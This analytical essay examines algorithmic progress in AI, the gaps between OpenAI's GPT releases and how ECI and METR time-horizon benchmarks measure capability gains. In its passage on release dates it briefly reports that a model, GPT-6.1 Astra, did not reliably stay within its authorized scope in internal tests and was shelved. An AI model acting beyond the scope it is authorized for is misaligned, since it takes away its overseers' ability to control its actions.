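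Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out what produced the gains from better algorithms. They began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. They tested five kinds of component on a small Transformer, including the procedure that adjusts the parameters and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

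The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but they measured only 7.9-fold. They then included generous published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade, almost 300 times as much.

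Almost all estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. If the saving grows with the size of the run, small experiments will miss most of it. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by training Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The projected gap for the training runs of 2017 was about 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

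Most other improvements didn't follow this pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one built from older components, the modern version saved about the same fraction of compute at every size.

They also identified, by calculation rather than experiment, another change that matters more at scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wasted little compute in small training runs but increasingly more in larger ones. The gain from switching depends on how many developers had followed the older advice, which is unclear.

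| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 compute levels | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100 percent |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growing compute, rather than a steady supply of discoveries, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. Their figures imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer trains the same Transformer design with 100 times as much compute, its advantage over an LSTM rises almost fivefold. An analyst who measures efficiency against LSTMs will record that gain as algorithmic progress,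 even though the developer made no new discovery.

The choice of baseline can determine whether algorithms appear to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of the series grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the models are always twice as efficient as that baseline.

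The 88 percent overstates how much progress came from compute, because it includes gains from the Transformer, which someone had to invent and which beat the LSTM even in small runs. A better guide is how much compute all the changes together would save at a small scale, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. In logarithms, 20-fold is about 37 percent of 3,360-fold, so the other 63 percent appeared only because developers trained larger models. If the same were true of recent progress, the algorithms' share in the example with 3-fold efficiency growth and 5-fold compute growth would fall from 41 percent to about 15 percent.

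### How much weight the finding can bear

The main weakness is how far the estimate extrapolates. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 figure is for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times as large. Over that range, a small error in either slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. However, the size of the total gain is much less certain than which changes contributed most to it.

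The total also depends on which training run represents the state of the art. The figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP follows the average trend for notable models, and GPT-4 used about 1,500 times as much. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes how the first version of the study projected its results to a higher level, 2 × 10²³ FLOP. At about that scale, the total gain was over 20,000-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. The later total of 3,360-fold is smaller than their estimate by a factor of 6.5.

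Better data could fill the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and text generated by other models. They also pay a lot for new training material, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent methods.

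The experiments also leave out advances made after 2023, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Nobody has shown whether the gains from these advances depend on scale to the same degree.

### Whether developers found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favored large training runs. In an appendix, they use a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could mean:

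capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. A developer with an A of 100 and a T of 10 has a capability of 10 × 10, or 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to make full use of the methods it already has. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000. If AI development works this way, progress stops soon after compute stops growing, however good the research is.

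They doubt that the historical pattern proves we live in such a world. Developers expected to have far more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well in large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed much more compute than they had, and no way to test them. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have worked on improving the results of small runs, as university labs do now. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever their circumstances make profitable.

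One figure in the same paper gives this some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and it was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't have contributed. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted give a combined gain of only about tenfold, even at 2023 scale. Researchers can evidently find large reductions in training time for small models when they try. But training time can also fall because code runs faster on the same chips, and the paper gives the figure in a footnote without a breakdown.

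The reply is mostly a conjecture about what researchers would have done under different conditions, and it doesn't establish how quickly they could change direction. According to a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, a method that works in small runs often does worse than expected in large ones. A field that has spent years on scaling may therefore have few good ideas ready for a fixed budget.

### Data that would separate the two readings

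The most direct test would be to train old and new methods side by side at several sizes, with runs far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at multiple scales for this reason. Such runs would show how much of past progress depended on scale, but not whether progress had to depend on it, because the historical record would look the same under both readings.

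Testing whether algorithmic progress depends on growing compute requires evidence on researchers whose compute isn't growing. If such a team keeps finding efficiency gains at close to the frontier's pace, its compute budget affected the direction of its research more than the pace. If its gains stop while those of better-funded teams continue, the gains came from compute. Comparing existing university and company labs wouldn't isolate the effect of compute, because they also differ in staff and borrow each other's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could instead give their own teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents in place of the staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

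Developers could also publish how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024. Without these figures, analysts who use growth accounting on recent generations have to guess how much of the progress came from compute.

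## What the gaps between GPT releases show

Commentators have twice concluded from OpenAI's GPT series that AI progress was slowing, first because GPT-4 took so long to arrive and later because GPT-5 disappointed them. Both times, they ignored how much compute and research spending went into each model, and they measured the gains badly. OpenAI has published enough information to correct some of these errors, but not enough for an exact comparison.

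### The long wait for GPT-4 and the disappointment of GPT-5

GPT-2 came out about 8 months after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3. The wait roughly doubled each time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, whereas another doubling would have put its release in late 2028.

Growth in compute explains most of the wait for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-number GPT release. At 5-fold growth a year, the trend since 2020, a 100-fold increase takes 34 months. Language models' training compute grew faster before 2020, so OpenAI could reach a 100-fold increase sooner. The wait would have lengthened even if each increase in compute had improved the models as much as before.

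OpenAI also held GPT-4 back after training it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November on the older GPT-3.5 and released GPT-4 the following March. If it had released GPT-4 as soon as training ended, GPT-5 would have seemed to take longer to arrive than GPT-4. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have been about 26 months instead of 33, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have been about 36 months instead of 29.

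Critics complained that GPT-5 improved too little. Obsolete collected the coverage, including a New Scientist headline about "modest gains" and a Financial Times article on whether AI was hitting a wall. It argues that people compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. ECI scores support this. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but 24 points above GPT-4.

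The New Scientist article did compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, and its author defended it with two tests. One was MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz on which GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86 percent, leaving GPT-5 room to add only a few points. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks large on tests with more room for higher scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent and GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

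Choosing tests that the old model did poorly on has its own bias, because it guarantees a better model plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI compared the two generations partly on such benchmarks and found dramatic gains both times, but it calls the approach naive and plans a more objective one.

### Three generations side by side

The table shows the inputs and gains for each of the three steps. The spending figures come from OpenAI's audited accounts, and each covers one full calendar year that falls within or overlaps the period.

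| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gap | 33 months | 29 months | 13 months |
| Growth in training compute | About 64-fold | Probably less than 25-fold | Undisclosed, but OpenAI's largest run so far |
| Research and development spending | No comparable figure | $7.8 billion in 2024 | $19.2 billion in 2025 |
| Growth in time horizon, original tasks | 36-fold | 25-fold | Not measured |
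| Growth in time horizon, revised tasks | GPT-3 not measured | 61-fold | Not measured |
| Gain in ECI | GPT-3 has no score | 24 points | 17 points |
| Gain in ECI per year | | 9.9 points | 15.8 points |

The 25-fold limit for GPT-5 comes from comparisons with other models. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-4.5 used slightly less than Grok 4, which used about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

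For Astra, OpenAI has disclosed only that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) adds that they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The article calls them 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 chips and that many racks would have about ten times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

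The number of chips gives a rough range for Astra's training compute. Each chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, they performed about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 39 times GPT-4's training compute. A 60-day run at 30 percent utilization would give 19 times, and a 120-day run at 50 percent utilization with the faster 8-bit numbers would give 130 times. These assumptions are illustrative, because OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor its utilization.

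Even the highest of these figures is far below the training compute expected for GPT-6 under the old pattern. Two 100-fold increases from GPT-4 would bring it to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which 5-fold annual growth would not reach until about the end of 2028. By training compute alone, Astra is closer to the GPT-5 expected under that pattern.

### How the choice of tasks changes the verdict

METR's original tasks give the only measurement that covers both GPT-3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI used them to calculate that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and then 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete saw a relative slowdown in similar figures, while noting that the second gap was shorter. Converting the gains to doubling times removes the slowdown:

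- A 36-fold increase is 5.2 doublings. Over 33 months, that is one every 6.4 months.
- A 25-fold increase is 4.6 doublings. Over 29 months, that is one every 6.2 months.

The pace barely changed on these tasks. But when METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated increase between the two models grew from 25-fold to 61-fold, or a doubling every 4.9 months.

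METR did not test GPT-3 on the revised tasks, because the software that lets newer models use tools would have needed significant changes to work with it. METR's long-run trend combines GPT-3's old horizon of nine seconds with the new values for later models. Doing the same here would give 23-fold growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or a doubling every 7.3 months, and progress would seem to have sped up by half with GPT-5.

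Comparing two generations is unreliable when one was measured on the original tasks and the other on the revised tasks. The revision lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35 percent and might have lowered GPT-3's too. If it had lowered both by the same percentage, the first increase would still be 36-fold, and progress would still have sped up, but by less than in the combined data.

Sampling error is also large. METR's intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Comparing the ends of these intervals gives an increase of between 17-fold and 300-fold. This range exaggerates the uncertainty because both models attempted the same tasks, but 25-fold is well inside it. METR also published these values before it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by a fifth and did not change GPT-4's, the increase would be 49-fold.

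METR considers the revised set an improvement. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, although METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The revised figures are therefore the better guide to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but comparisons with GPT-3 have to use the original ones. Neither set shows a slowdown at GPT-5, though how much progress sped up, if it did, depends on which set is used.

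We can't use Astra to answer the question, because METR's tracker had no time horizon for it when the model launched. It also had none for GPT-5.5, which came out in April. METR's current tasks may be too easy to measure Astra's horizon, since METR trusts them only up to 16 hours. Astra scored 17 ECI points higher than GPT-5, which implies a horizon of about 38 hours if five points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as Epoch AI estimated when it launched the index.

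### The gain from GPT-5 to Astra

On the ECI, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-5 at 150, and it scored Astra at 167 in September 2026. OpenAI's models therefore gained 9.9 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 15.8 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

The difference is probably too large to be noise. GPT-4's 90 percent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which puts the rate of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 between 8.3 and 12.2 points a year. If Astra's score is as uncertain as GPT-5.5 Pro's, about three points each way, the later rate is between 13 and 19 points a year.

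OpenAI spent much more to achieve the faster gain. Its research and development spending rose 2.5-fold in 2025, and its total compute spending has grown about 3-fold a year. The two annual rates of gain therefore don't show that research became easier.

They also don't show that progress sped up after GPT-5. Scores for the models in between place the change earlier.

| Period | Best OpenAI model at start and end | Gain in ECI | Gain per year |
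|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 points | 2 points |
| May 2024 to August 2025 | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 21.2 points | 17 points |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 17 points | 16 points |

The average of 9.9 points a year combines 14 months of almost no measured progress with 15 months of very fast progress. OpenAI's pace after GPT-5 was about the same as in the year before it. Someone who compares only the numbered models will see the speed-up a generation late and may look for its cause in the wrong year. The first row is the least certain because the uncertainty in GPT-4's score is larger than the gain.

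### Why GPT-5 was not 100 times larger than GPT-4

OpenAI first tried a larger model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks this was probably an attempt at GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

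By then, better post-training techniques offered a cheaper way to improve models than more pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustrative budget for GPT-4.5, tripling the $200 million spent on pre-training would have cost another $400 million, while tripling the $2 million spent on post-training would have cost another $4 million. With the new techniques, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

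OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that this would have taken too long. Post-training a reasoning model means running it on a large number of practice problems, which takes more time and compute for a larger model. Post-training also requires good problems, which people have to design and collect, and many experiments to find settings that work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in coding, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

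A pre-training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's was out of reach anyway. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so 100 times the compute would have taken about 800,000 H100s running for months. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, half as large, would have occupied about half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Only xAI was thought to have a single site big enough. Other developers would have had to split the run between sites, which is less efficient.

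A 100-fold increase in compute every two years seems unrealistic, since it requires tenfold growth a year. The same increase every three years requires a little under fivefold growth a year, which is close to the actual trend. On that schedule, a GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have been due around March 2026, seven months after OpenAI released the actual GPT-5.

OpenAI used experimental compute to find a large improvement, in a year when its research compute nearly doubled by Epoch AI's projection. An analyst who looked only at final training runs would miss that experimental compute and conclude that the improvement required no extra resources.

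Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once developers had scaled post-training to more than a small share of the total. OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run supports this prediction. One forecast put the first pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, but the chip count OpenAI disclosed for Astra is too vague to show whether it reached that scale sooner.

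### What a different name would have changed

OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for any of several models. The table shows how the two most recent generations would have looked under three choices. It dates models by their release, which for o3 came four months after its announcement in December 2024.

| Model named GPT-5 | Release gap after GPT-4 | ECI gain per year from GPT-4 | ECI gain per year to Astra |
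|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 23 months | 5.8 points | 19.4 points |
| o3 | 25 months | 10.0 points | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5, as released | 29 months | 9.9 points | 15.8 points |

OpenAI probably intended to call GPT-4.5 "GPT-5". If it had, GPT-5 would have been a far greater disappointment, and progress to GPT-6 would have seemed more than three times as fast. If it had given the name to o3 instead, progress would have seemed to speed up by less than 50%.

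### Smaller steps, more often

Customers usually compare a new model with the one they used the week before. As developers release models more often, the improvement customers see at each release shrinks, even if the pace of progress stays the same. If a developer gains 15 points a year, each new model improves by 15 points with annual releases, but by fewer than 4 with releases every three months.

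| New model | Gain over the previous numbered model | Gain over OpenAI's best earlier release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36-fold longer time horizon | 9-fold longer than GPT-3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 25-fold longer time horizon, 24 ECI points | 1.5-fold longer than o3, 2.5 points above o3-pro |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17 ECI points | 5 points above GPT-5.5 Pro |

The horizons in the table are from METR's original tasks. The horizon grew 9-fold for people who moved from ChatGPT's first model to GPT-4 in March 2023. It grew 1.5-fold for those who moved from o3 to GPT-5, because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in earlier models. This explains much of the disappointment with GPT-5 without assuming that progress slowed. Astra's gain over the model users had just before it was about twice GPT-5's in ECI points, although Astra improved less on the previous numbered model.

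Competitors' releases have made the visible step between GPT generations even smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of the ECI as a record. GPT-4 led for nearly a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. GPT-5 led for two months before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro narrowly beat it, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed both six weeks later.

OpenAI now sets records more often. It released six models with record ECI scores in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and five in the first nine months after GPT-5. More compute makes this easier because one large run no longer uses most of a company's chips. The 10²⁷ FLOP run that You considered would have taken about half of OpenAI's GPUs in early 2025. Astra's 100,000 chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, roughly a seventh of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. The rest could serve customers, run experiments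 and train other models.

Because post-training is cheap, a developer can also improve an existing model several times before pre-training a new one. It is unclear how much OpenAI has done this. When Stratechery asked whether Astra came from a new pre-training run, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details.

A bigger budget can pay for larger gains per release, more frequent releases, or some of each. If OpenAI uses it to release models more often, the gaps between releases shorten and each gain shrinks, but neither change is evidence about the return on its research.

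Progress can stay on trend even when the gap between releases grows. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals in how often it released models. OpenAI had gone 133 days without beating GPT-5.5 Pro's ECI score, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored slightly lower. Astra then scored about 5.3 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. Over those 133 days, that is a rate of 14.5 points a year, almost exactly the trend for the frontier as a whole.

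### Other reasons for a release date

Competition can bring a release forward. In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused less important projects and moved teams to the company's language models in response to Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'*. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 28 days after GPT-5.1, and scored 3.7 points higher, a rate of 48 points a year. GPT-5.1 had scored slightly below GPT-5, which came out 98 days before it. Rates calculated over gaps this short mostly reflect scheduling and measurement error.

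The cost of serving customers affects which model a developer releases. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which Epoch AI lists as a possible reason for GPT-5's size. Epoch AI isn't sure this mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one.

Prices changed a lot between generations. Obsolete puts the price of processing a million tokens at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5. Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which averages $20 with three input tokens for every output token. That is almost six times the GPT-5 price, if Obsolete's figure assumes a similar mix. So GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 while being much cheaper, but Astra's improvement over GPT-5 came with a higher price. Comparing only ECI scores leaves out this price difference, which favors GPT-5.

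The main improvement in a later update can also be lower cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the developer's own figures are right, comparing only top scores would miss most of the improvement.

Safety decisions can delay a model or stop its release. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's highest risk level. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already done the research for that model, so outsiders could no longer see all of the company's progress in its public models.

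### A procedure for comparing generations fairly

The problems above suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to compare two periods of a developer's progress:

1. Choose two periods of similar length and take the developer's best public model at the start and end of each, whatever its name. Periods of a year or more keep scheduling and measurement error from dominating.
2. Score all the models on the same version of one measure, with similar amounts of inference compute, and convert the gains to a yearly rate.
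3. Count research compute and staff over the same periods, not just the final training runs, and adjust the spending for changes in prices.
4. Report the gain per year and the gain per unit of input separately.
5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable dates, measures and delays, and keep only the conclusions that survive.

OpenAI's audited accounts make it possible to try this for 2024 and 2025, although they don't separate research compute from other research costs.

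| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best OpenAI model at the start of the year | GPT-4, 126.2 | o1, 142.7 |
| Best OpenAI model at the end of the year | o1, 142.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 |
| Gain in ECI | 16.5 points | 12.4 points |
| Research and development spending | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Gain per billion dollars | 2.1 points | 0.65 points |

The yearly gain fell by a quarter, and the gain per dollar fell by more than two thirds. Most of the drop in gain per dollar came from spending, which rose 2.5-fold. That increase alone would have cut the gain per dollar by about 60 percent, even if OpenAI had gained 16.5 points again.

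Spending takes time to produce a model, so we can also match each year's budget with the gains from the middle of that year to the middle of the next. The gains become 18.7 and 14.2 points, and the gain per dollar still falls by almost the same percentage. Counting o3 from its announcement in December 2024 moves another 4.4 points into 2024 and makes the fall steeper, though OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it. Adjusting for cheaper compute would also make the fall steeper, because the 2025 budget would have bought more than 2.5 times as much research as the 2024 budget.

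The return per dollar is lower in 2025 than in 2024 under all these checks. But OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models brought an unusually large gain in 2024, so comparing these two years can't establish a trend.

Some problems remain whatever dates or measures the analyst chooses. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5 or Astra, so no one outside the company can tell how much of those models' gains came from compute and how much from better methods. OpenAI's researchers also learn from rivals and published work, and its budget doesn't include what others spent on that research. A release date shows only that the model existed by then. OpenAI finished GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it to the public and hasn't given similar dates for its later models.

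The budget also pays for work that the ECI doesn't measure. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 covered Sora, its video generator, which it has since canceled to focus on other products. Brockman says that much of the compute for Astra went into safety and alignment. OpenAI's ECI gain per dollar could therefore rise if it moves money from video to language models, or fall if it moves money into safety, without any change in the quality of its research.

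## Why measured progress sped up after 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since then. Among models without this training, the best score rose only 6 points a year. Compute does not obviously explain the speedup, because growth in new chip capacity slowed sharply after 2023 and nobody has shown that training runs began to grow faster.

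Some of the speed-up could be a delayed effect of the 2023 surge, since chips take months to install and models take months to train. Other likely causes are that developers moved spending to reinforcement learning, testers let newer models use more inference compute, and AI systems began to do some of the research.

### A jump and a faster trend

Epoch AI gets the two rates by sorting record-setting models into two groups and fitting a straight line to each. One group has ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The other has thirteen reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The groups overlap by more than five months, so the two rates describe two kinds of model rather than two periods.

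The reasoning line starts higher and rises faster than the non-reasoning line. It was 4.7 points higher when OpenAI released o1-mini, or about nine months of progress at the old rate, and 8.3 points higher by the release of GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* ignores the type of model. It takes the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and looks for the single bend that best fits the data.

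| | Comparison by type of model | Comparison by date |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate | 6 points a year | 8.3 points a year (6–11) |
| Faster rate | 14 points a year | 15.5 points a year (13–18) |
| Start of the faster rate | September 2024 | April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) |
| Can scores jump suddenly? | Yes | No |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. The interval for the bend ends three weeks before the first reasoning models came out, probably because the method requires the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump in September, the best fit starts the steeper line some months early. If we extend the two lines from the comparison by type backward, they also cross too early, in February 2024, when no reasoning model was on the market. The April date is therefore weak evidence that anything changed that spring. Epoch AI also warns that a real acceleration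 may be more gradual than a single bend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on four measures of capability. The analysts fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted the following six months. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well. Progress clearly sped up on these measures, but the data can't show whether it changed pace once or is still accelerating.

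The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and math, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, so progress may have sped up less on other kinds of work.

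A single score can hide large differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's math version of the index but 164 on its software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that on every measure of AI capability, not only the ECI, an extra point can mean a larger improvement at some levels than at others, so a speed-up could come from the choice of scale. The ECI and the time horizon use very different scales and sped up at about the same time, which makes this explanation less likely. But both depend heavily on programming tasks.

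### Why the time horizon can't settle it

Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. METR's own figures show a bigger change. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered its recent horizons by up to 20 percent to correct them, so 89 days is probably a little too short.

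The horizons on METR's original tasks show how much the result depends on the newest models.

| Period | Horizon at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 5.4 to 29.6 minutes | 7.8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 29.6 to 289 minutes | 4.0 months |

The growth rate seems to have almost doubled, but METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, running from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The second doubling time would be 7.0 months at the low end, barely shorter than the first, and 2.4 months at the high end.

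To measure a horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. The best models now complete most of the tasks, and few of the remaining ones are long enough, so one more success or failure can change the result a lot. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", the limit of what it trusts its tasks to measure. A lower bound can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down, so the ECI is the better evidence for 2026.

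### What the November 2026 revision changed

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch AI previously estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The formula linking a model's capability to its expected scores stayed the same.

The new method also gives each benchmark its own level of noise:

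standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the model's expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise when the expected score is 50 percent. If σ is 10 percentage points, a model with an expected score of 50 percent will typically score between 40 and 60 percent. The standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90 percent and to 2 points at 99 percent. An unexpected result on a noisy benchmark now changes a model's ECI less than the same result on a reliable one.

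Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. It previously required four scores of any size, but scores near 0 or 100 percent are weak evidence of a model's exact level. The revision also makes it easier to compare two models directly. In September, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with nearly identical ranges. Each sample from the new fit contains a score for every model, so an analyst can count the samples in which one model outscores the other.

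The revision may have changed the size of the speed-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 still anchor the scale, so the rate between their releases remains 17.7 points a year, and only the rates before and after could have changed. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126.2 in Epoch AI's September table. If 122 is the revised score, the rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 6.3 points a year instead of 3.0, and progress then sped up about threefold instead of sixfold. However, the September table also gave 122 to a later version of GPT-4, so Globaia may have used that version's score by mistake.

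The leader's score of 174 is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect faster progress or a stretched scale. The trend from September projected 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of that range. On November 5, Epoch AI's dashboard still gave rates of 14 and 6 points, which were based on scores from September 1. Until Epoch AI repeats that analysis, it is safer not to mix scores from before and after the revision.

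### The move to reinforcement learning

The first reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, so developers could increase it quickly without a much larger budget. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). The two models came out four months apart, while total training compute takes 17 months to grow tenfold if it grows 5-fold a year.

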